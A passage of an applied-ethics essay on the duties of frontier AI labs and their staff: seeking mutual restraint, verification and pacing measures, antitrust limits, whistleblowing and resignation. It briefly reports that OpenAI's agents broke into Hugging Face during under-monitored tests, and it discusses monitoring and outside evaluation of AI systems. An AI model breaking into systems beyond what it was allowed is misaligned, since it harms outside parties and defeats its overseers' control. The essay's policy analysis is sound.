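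Cripps distinguishes three kinds of duty in such a case. A mimicking duty is to step off the bridge, as a fair plan for clearing it would require. A promotional duty is to try to get the whole crowd to leave, and the third kind is to help the children directly. Cripps gives priority to promotion, because stepping off alone may achieve nothing. *Individual Climate Justice Duties* applies the idea to people in rich countries, who Cripps assumes ought to act together on climate change. For a lab, pausing unilaterally would be mimicking, and working for a limit on every lab would be promotion.

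*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* objects that people should first leave the group that does the damage, for example by cutting their own emissions. That seems right for anyone whose own contribution is dangerous, which includes each frontier lab because there are so few of them. A lab's duty to promote mutual restraint therefore adds to its duty not to endanger people and does not replace it.

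The philosopher Stephanie Collins defends a similar duty on different grounds in a 2013 paper, *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties*. She argues that a crowd of strangers cannot have a duty because, unlike a company or a state, it has no way of making decisions. But if a swimmer is drowning and no one person can help, each stranger on the beach can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can. For example, somebody shouts for strong swimmers, a few people answer, and somebody takes charge. Once the group exists, it has a duty to attempt the rescue, and its members have to do their parts.

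The frontier labs are like the strangers on the beach. Each can make its own decisions, but the industry as a whole has no way of deciding to slow down. If Collins is right, it makes little sense to blame the industry for not making that decision, but we can blame each lab that does nothing to help create a body that could make it.

Collins also thinks each person's steps should respond to what the others do. Someone whose shouts for help go unanswered may stop shouting and run for a lifeguard. Likewise, a lab whose rivals ignore its offers does not have to keep making them, but it should try another route, such as asking a government to set the limit.

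### Acts that would count

A duty to "promote" something can seem too vague for anyone to breach. A lab leader might give one speech about cooperation and claim to have done enough, and it would be hard to say how many speeches the duty requires.

The duty to seek mutual restraint leaves people a choice of means, as many familiar duties do, but it can still be clearly breached. Parents, for example, must educate their children. They can choose a school or teach them at home, but a parent who does neither has plainly failed in that duty.

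| | Would count | Would be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Publishing the terms on which it would slow down, and how outsiders could check | Lobbying against a limit it has asked for in public |
| Executive | Asking the government how rivals may lawfully negotiate | Rejecting a rival's offer without naming better terms |
| Engineer | Building tools that can detect a forbidden training run | Telling friends that only a joint slowdown would work, but never raising it at the lab |
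| Investor | Promising to keep funding a lab that slows down with its rivals | Threatening to pull out if it does |

Nobody has to do everything in the middle column. How much a person should do depends on what they can achieve and what they would have to sacrifice. A chief executive who can call the head of a rival lab has a greater duty than an engineer whose visa depends on the job.

### How evidence can stop a race

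In an assurance game, a small amount of evidence can be enough to stop a race. With the payoffs used earlier (3 if both labs hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone), a lab does better by holding back if it thinks the probability *r* that its rival will also hold back is above one half.

Suppose two labs would both gladly stop, but each thinks there is only a 45% chance that the other will. They race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. If either had given the other enough evidence to raise that estimate to 55%, both would have stopped. The people most at risk have no part in the labs' decisions and can't supply this evidence. A lab that could easily supply it but withholds it therefore wrongs them, which is why disclosure can be a moral duty.

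The problem is harder with several rivals. If a lab has four rivals, and even one of them racing would make the others' restraint useless, the lab needs a better than even chance that all four will hold back. If the rivals choose independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be at least about 84% likely to do so, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

Verification helps by lowering the threshold. The payoff of 0 assumes that a lab learns too late that its rival was cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch the rival early enough for the lab to resume and end up with 0.8. Holding back is then the better choice when

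3*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*) > 2*r* + (1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1/6.

Holding back is now worth the risk for the lab even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. With four rivals, the required probability that each will comply falls from 84% to 64%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams sometimes take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Evidence that a lab has stopped a training run is therefore safer to share than evidence that it has made a breakthrough.

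Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for racing, because reassurance won't help them. If racing alone has a payoff of 4, a fine worth more than 1 point makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. A lab that believes it is in this position should ask for the fine.

### From the staff statement to the White House accord

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that these tools did not exist. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also did not propose a limit or a date, or say what they would do if the government did nothing.

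The signatories of the nonbinding statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Signing probably carried little risk for most of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Some employees may still have seen a risk, since 267 of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list were anonymous.

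John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it too. Common knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, where each lab has to guess what the others expect. But the statement only made it common knowledge that many employees want the option of slowing down, and their wanting it is no evidence that their employers would use it.

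Nate Soares thinks the signatories played down the danger. He argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or above 90%, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz replies that softer wording won more signatures. This is a fair defence of a first statement, but it gets weaker if the signatories never make a stronger one.

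Five weeks later, state lawmakers in effect sent the request back to the labs. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They wrote that the labs had the expertise and "the moral responsibility" to do so. The employees and the lawmakers can both be right, as long as neither the labs nor the government uses the other's inaction as a reason to wait.

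Amodei proposed three steps that same month. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic, which would have to give up some secrecy. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

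On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

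The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and he was right in the sense that a company that signs a promise ought to keep it. But the promise required little of any company that already had such controls or planned to introduce them. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its most useful part may be an agreement to meet regularly about safety standards, which gives the labs a place to discuss limits.

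In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Such a law would bind both Anthropic and its American rivals, but so far it is only a proposal. Amodei also declined to ask for some things that would have suited his company, saying in passages that Mowshowitz quotes that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from being sued.

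### A shared yardstick

Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity and published OpenAI's own figures. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure about what comes next in a text as someone guessing among four equally likely options. The pretraining loss that researchers usually report is the logarithm of perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab could adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

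In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, which a rival could take as a reason to negotiate or to hurry. The publication did not commit OpenAI to any limit.

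Perplexity also fails to capture many improvements in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would hardly have slowed that progress. Labs' scores are hard to compare as well, because labs train on different data and divide text into different units.

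Altman called the publication OpenAI's most important in some time and hoped that the field would agree to common limits. In an essay that month, he and Greg Brockman praised competition between labs. These positions are compatible, since labs can compete under common limits, as racing teams do under limits on engine size. But both positions required little of Altman, and neither binds OpenAI.

Twelve days after Pachocki's proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied by publishing his company's loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomed shared measures but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Zarkesh had feared that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to almost any limit. Kaplan did raise objections, but he also disclosed information that labs rarely share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace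 of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed three other measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI can now test Anthropic's willingness by asking which combination of measures it would accept.

### Antitrust law

Labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn some, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

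Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A lab that lost a similar case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. Courts have reason to be suspicious of a safety agreement because it might also be a very profitable cartel, since labs that agreed to train fewer models could save billions and keep the same customers.

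Felstead shows how the problem affects a plan for coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Under their plan, each developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops work on any that fail. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once researchers have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety standards.

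If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, it runs little legal risk but gives its rivals little assurance. A formal agreement gives more assurance but might be automatically illegal. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but they also help prove that the labs made an illegal agreement.

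The White House accord probably doesn't solve the antitrust problem. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials did not make price-fixing legal. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead doubts Congress will pass one soon. But the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

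Antitrust law therefore gives a lab a good reason not to sign a private contract with its rivals now, but it is a poor excuse if the lab has never asked for the law or the guidance to change. Each lab can also adopt its own limit, as Pachocki proposed, without waiting for those changes.

### Verification, China and suspicion

Labs also need to be able to check that their rivals are keeping to a limit. A ban on "capabilities work" would be easy to evade if a lab could call the same work safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power that labs spend on capabilities work and counting doubtful cases toward the limit. The simplest rule would count everything a lab does, but that would also restrict its safety research, so they accept a more complicated rule and suggest removing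 some of its exceptions if it proves too hard to apply.

Outside evaluators can check a lab's private records without passing them to its rivals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Verification could still work without publishing such evidence, since a rival mainly needs to know whether Anthropic has kept its promise. But both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so an evaluator may not always be able to give a simple yes or no.

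Even if China is racing, American labs can slow down together by less than their lead. If Chinese labs are six months behind, American labs could agree to a two-month delay and still be four months ahead. Amodei makes a similar argument, and wants to keep export controls on chips to help preserve the lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start with regulation at home. But a six-month lead is too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A delay that long would require China to slow down too, or export controls that greatly increased the lead. American labs should therefore support talks with China while taking the shorter delay that their lead already allows.

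Critics also suspect that labs ask for rules to keep out smaller competitors, or to advertise how powerful their products are. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) answers that he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere too. But a sincere executive might still propose an unfair rule, such as paperwork that only a giant company could afford. Asking whom a proposed rule would restrict is more useful. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leading labs first and give smaller ones time to catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would do the opposite.

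Others suspect that asking for rules is a substitute for following them, as it is for Sinnott-Armstrong's driver, who campaigns against Sunday drives but keeps taking them. Asking for a law does not excuse a lab from precautions it already owes. The request also means little if the lab lobbies against the law, as Bores accused OpenAI of doing over mandatory audits.

### A test for sincere efforts

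An effort is better evidence of sincerity if a lab that intended to keep racing would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is willing to hold back. The rival then signs a public statement, which 90% of willing labs would sign, but so would 80% of unwilling ones. The lab should raise its estimate only to

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

Now suppose that the rival instead lets inspectors watch its training runs and report any that break a published limit. If 60% of willing labs would do this but only 10% of unwilling ones, the estimate rises to

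(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 80%.

The signature leaves the lab below the 50% threshold, so it goes on racing. The inspections take it well above the threshold.

By this test, the July statement and the White House accord are weak evidence, because a company could sign either and go on much as before. OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures is somewhat stronger evidence because it helped competitors, though Zarkesh suspected that a limit based on those figures would suit OpenAI. Anthropic's decision to let in evaluators is also stronger evidence, and would be stronger still if the evaluators could publish more of their findings.

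The best evidence that a lab seeks mutual restraint would be an offer that a rival could accept. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A lab could specify all three in its offer. For example, it could promise to start no training run above a stated size for 90 days once inspectors had confirmed that four named rivals had also stopped, and let an outside panel decide when to resume. If its lawyers thought even making the offer was risky, the lab could first send the text to the Justice Department and publish the reply.

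## Warning the public about dangers inside a lab

Outside evaluators see only part of what a lab does, so employees are often the first to learn of a danger. An employee who tells the public may lose their job and may break a promise of confidentiality. The philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis disagree about when an employee has to speak anyway.

### Preventing harm or ending one's part in it

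In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes De George's rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large companies. They may go public about a product if it will do serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, up to the board of directors. Going public becomes a duty only if they also have "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. For example, an engineer at a car company must go public if he or she has test reports showing that the brakes fail in cold weather, the board does nothing, and a regulator could order a recall. Without the reports, the engineer may go public but doesn't have to.

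In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that theories like this do not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His example is Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster. Boisjoly is a classic whistleblower, yet his testimony could not save the shuttle's crew, who were already dead.

Davis thinks employees should speak out to avoid complicity. In a later version of the theory, which CIO Wiki quotes, an employee who believes that the firm is doing serious wrong must speak if their own work "will contribute … to the wrong" unless they reveal what they know. This applies even if they don't expect speaking out to prevent anything. Davis also counts only people who still belong to the firm as whistleblowers, which excludes anyone who resigns before speaking out.

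Critics of Davis object that governments protect whistleblowers to prevent harm, not to give employees a clear conscience. His theory also places no duty on a lab's cook who overhears executives agreeing to hide a failed safety test, because the cook's work contributes almost nothing to the wrong. De George's rule could require the cook to speak, given good enough proof. But it treats the cook and the engineer who built the model alike, whereas Davis can explain why we expect more of the engineer. The two theories are compatible if people have a duty to prevent serious harm when they are well placed to do so, and those who help to cause the harm have a further duty not to help in silence.

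### A danger that nobody can document

An employee who fears that a model not yet trained might cause a catastrophe cannot photograph the danger, as a car engineer can photograph a cracked brake disc. If no law forbids the lab to build the model, the employee cannot point to a broken rule either. De George's rule then allows employees to keep quiet about the worst danger they know of. Davis's theory may not allow this, because if it is wrong to risk people's lives without asking them, the lab is already doing wrong and its employees are contributing. The theory still requires the employee's belief to be justified, so a hunch creates no duty.

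| What the employee knows | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer has a report of a failed test that the lab is hiding | Must speak if the board does nothing and publicity would prevent serious harm | Must speak if the engineer's work contributes to the wrong |
| An engineer has good reasons to fear a future model, but no documents | May speak after trying every internal channel | Must speak if the lab is already doing wrong by taking the risk |
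| A cook has a recording of executives hiding a failed test | Must speak on the same terms as the engineer with the report | No duty based on complicity |

De George's demand for strong evidence that a warning will succeed is too strict when the stakes are this high. Suppose a warning has a 1% chance of making a lab take a precaution that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Parfit's rule is to multiply the size of an effect by its probability, so the warning would save 80 lives on average (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.000001). The harm from speaking might outweigh that benefit, but the small chance of success does not by itself make speaking optional.

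The demand for documents is easier to defend, and easier to meet than it looks, because employees can often document what the lab is doing now even when they can't document a future disaster. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites a New York Times report of one such case. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees could have documented the lack of monitoring without knowing what the agents would do. If they had then gone to the board and the board had not acted, De George would have permitted them to go public, provided the likely harm was serious. He would have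 required them to go public only if they had strong evidence that publicity would prevent that harm, for instance by getting a regulator to step in.

De George holds that employees must complain internally before they may go public. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* gives a reason to think that they owe it to others to speak up internally, whether or not they plan to go public. It argues that people can become complicit by keeping quiet when they have a duty to discuss with others what they ought to do. An engineer who thinks a training run is dangerous and says nothing at the planning meeting may therefore be at fault, even if telling a journalist would be too risky.

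### What Hubinger and Marks said

In early September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, two current employees confirmed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. Marks said that companies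 kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

By De George's rule, Hubinger and Marks were free to speak but probably had no duty to. The harm they feared was extremely serious, and Anthropic's leaders already knew about it, since Amodei had given similar odds himself. But an impartial observer cannot check one person's estimate of the odds. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though it also considered ignoring people who see unreleased models reckless. Hubinger and Marks also had no strong evidence that speaking would prevent anything. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Amodei called on the industry to slow down within days and Altman agreed, but this does not show that the posts influenced either of them.

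Davis's theory is harder to apply because the duty begins when a person believes their firm is doing serious wrong, and Hubinger may think Anthropic is doing as well as anyone could in bad circumstances. But if the labs wrong the public by risking people's lives without asking them, both men had good reason to see it and a duty to say what they knew. Their most useful disclosure was that Anthropic had no plan. Many people had already heard the odds, but the lack of a plan is a fact about the company that Hubinger is well placed to know.

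Hubinger and Marks continued to contribute to what Anthropic builds after they spoke out. Their position resembles that of a chemical plant worker who warns the town that a tank may burst and then goes back to work. The townspeople will probably want the worker to stay if the job is to repair the tank, but if the job is to keep filling it, they will be furious about that even though they are grateful for the warning. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they are more like the repairer, unless their work mainly allows Anthropic to build more dangerous models. A pretraining researcher who posted the same words would have met a duty to inform people, but would still be to blame for making the model more dangerous.

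Developers who publicly admit that they knew the danger are no more blameworthy for admitting it, because blame depends on what they knew, as it does for a driver who knows the brakes are faulty. A colleague who knows as much and keeps quiet has also withheld a warning. If candour counted against people, anyone at a lab would be safest saying nothing.

Critics who accuse AI labs of hype suspect that employees' warnings mainly help the labs. If a warning did, it could make the employee more blameworthy. A post that describes AI as terrifying and the writer's employer as well-meaning, for example, might well attract recruits. Employees can make this less likely by asking their employer to do something against its commercial interest, such as delaying a specific model until it passes a specified test.

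### The cost of speaking and the protection of the law

Employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, and some whistleblowers go to prison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) therefore raises the question of whether speaking out can be a duty. Staff at AI companies have also risked losing shares they had already earned. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

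That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They also said that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

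California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of this protection. It covers warnings about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a danger that might kill 30 people falls below the threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher who discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. It also protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not posts on social media. Hubinger and Marks may well have jobs that qualify, and the harm they described is far above the threshold, but the law doesn't protect their warnings because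 they posted them on X.

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further by protecting AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresees the Hugging Face break-in and tells a government body. It is unclear whether present law would protect that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar standard but covers only government staff, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

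Sayidali and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the bill had not become law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of the defence bill in mid-November. Until Congress passes such a law, someone who warns of a legal but dangerous project often has to rely on the employer's goodwill.

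Even a good law cannot remove all the risk, because an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely rule out retaliation in such a firing, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove it.

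### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups disputing the company's reasons for dismissing them, and OpenAI responded the next day.

According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

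The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

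The House Democrats' letter adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages both to hide misconduct and to protect private conversations, so the setting alone doesn't prove either account. The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

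If the researchers' work was authorised, as they say, they may not have been whistleblowers. If they broke OpenAI's rules, as the company says, whether they were justified depends on what they shared and why. An independent reviewer could examine the messages and policies, and check whether OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff the same way.

The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the company had good grounds for dismissing them, because colleagues who can't tell which account is true won't know what is safe to say, and will avoid saying even things that are allowed. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. The argument is most persuasive as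 a case for letting someone other than the employer settle such disputes.

### Secrets, harmful details and false alarms

Confidentiality is a duty, and safety work often depends on it, because labs will show outsiders much less if they expect every document to leak. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* connects control over personal information with personal autonomy. This gives a patient a strong claim to keep an illness secret, but a company has no such private life. Its claim to secrecy depends mostly on its employees' promises and the need to protect its work from competitors. Neither gives the company a right to hide a serious danger from the people at risk.

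Some secrets protect the public, though. If an employee proves that a model can help make a biological weapon by publishing the model's instructions, the proof itself could help someone build one. Publishing a new training method could also speed up every other lab. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that leaking state secrets can be justified if the leaker acts within suitable limits and reveals something that the public ought to know and discuss. By that standard, an AI employee could tell the public that a model failed a weapons test and that executives released it anyway, and give the details only to a regulator with the expertise to check them. This can also satisfy De George's demand for evidence that would convince an impartial observer, because that observer can be the regulator.

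A false alarm can ruin a manager's reputation or delay a useful medicine, and TU Delft warns that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation. Suppose that one in 20 of the dangers employees suspect is real, and that they report 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 suspicions, 50 are real and lead to 45 reports, while the other 950 lead to 95. Only 45 of the 140 reports, or 32%, are then correct.

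Even so, it may be right to encourage all 140 reports. If a confidential check costs $1 million, the lab spends about $3.1 million for each real danger it finds, which is cheap if one of them could cause a billion dollars of damage. Sending them all to the press would do much more harm, and people would soon stop listening. Employees therefore need less evidence to approach a safety team or a regulator than to approach the public. They can also skip internal channels that would be useless or too slow, for example if the executive who receives complaints is hiding the test results and the release is tomorrow.

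Warnings of extinction are unusual because people may never learn whether they were justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over a decade also sees a 90% chance that humanity survives, so survival would not show that the warning was unjustified. A statement that the lab skipped a test, or has no plan for controlling its next model, is more useful because others can check it now.

### What a lab owes in return

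A lab that asks employees to raise concerns internally has to give them a channel that can change a decision. If researchers report that nobody is properly monitoring the models being tested, an executive with the power to stop the tests should have to answer them in writing within a few days. If the executive refuses to delay the tests, the researchers should be able to take the matter to the board, and then to an outside body, without the executive's permission.

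Labs also owe their staff protection from retaliation. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise needs an exception for people who recklessly publish weapons instructions or steal a model's weights, but the employer alone should not decide who falls under it. If a lab fires someone soon after they raise a safety concern, it should have to show an independent reviewer that it would have fired them anyway. A departing employee's shares should not depend on silence, because the lab would then be paying to keep the public uninformed.

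Finally, employees need the right to disagree with their employer in public. They can say "I think this release is a mistake" without revealing a trade secret, and a lab that asks the public to trust its judgement should let the public hear from staff who don't. Hubinger and Marks spoke under their own names while working at Anthropic, but Amodei had already said much the same about the danger. It would be stronger evidence of the company's tolerance if an employee wrote that Anthropic should cancel its next model and still had their job a year later.

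## Refusing dangerous work and resigning

An employee whose warnings change nothing can still stop doing the work. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, and the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to do so for moral reasons.

### A reason that lapsed

Rotblat realised in February 1939 that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible. He tried to put the idea out of his mind, but reconsidered because he feared that German scientists would build one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He began experiments in Liverpool late in 1939 and moved to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944.

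There, Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb gradually weakened. When he saw how much effort the bomb required, he doubted that Germany could build one during the war, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. *Rotblat Account* calls this "a disagreeable shock". In October, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

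He justified the work as a lesser evil, an argument that facts could refute, and he quit when they did. He could have left sooner, but even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was a serious reason to stay.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason and stayed after it no longer applied. They most often cited curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

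Ending the war with Japan was a new justification for building the atomic bomb. It needed its own defence, and people already doing the work had a motive to accept it too easily. Curiosity did not justify continuing, and scientists who waited for the test before objecting would be objecting to a bomb that already existed. Around the time of the test in July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging restraint, but it did not reach President Truman before he used the bomb.

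Anyone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause if necessary lost that reason in February 2026. They may have found another reason to stay, but they should ask whether they would take the job today for the new reason.

Rotblat's exit did little to stop the bomb. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, and even after he refuted it, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn from his example. Leaving also did not undo his earlier work, and he felt especially responsible because he had helped start the British research. He moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. Forty years later, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar war.

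### Ways to stop

Lab employees have more options than Rotblat had.

| | Effect on the person's own complicity | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | Ends it for that task only | A colleague may do the task instead, perhaps later or less well |
| Moving to safer work | Reduces it, unless the new work mainly helps the lab release models | The lab loses a capabilities researcher and gains someone who may reduce the danger |
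| Resigning quietly | Adds nothing further to it | The lab may slow down a little, but nobody learns why |
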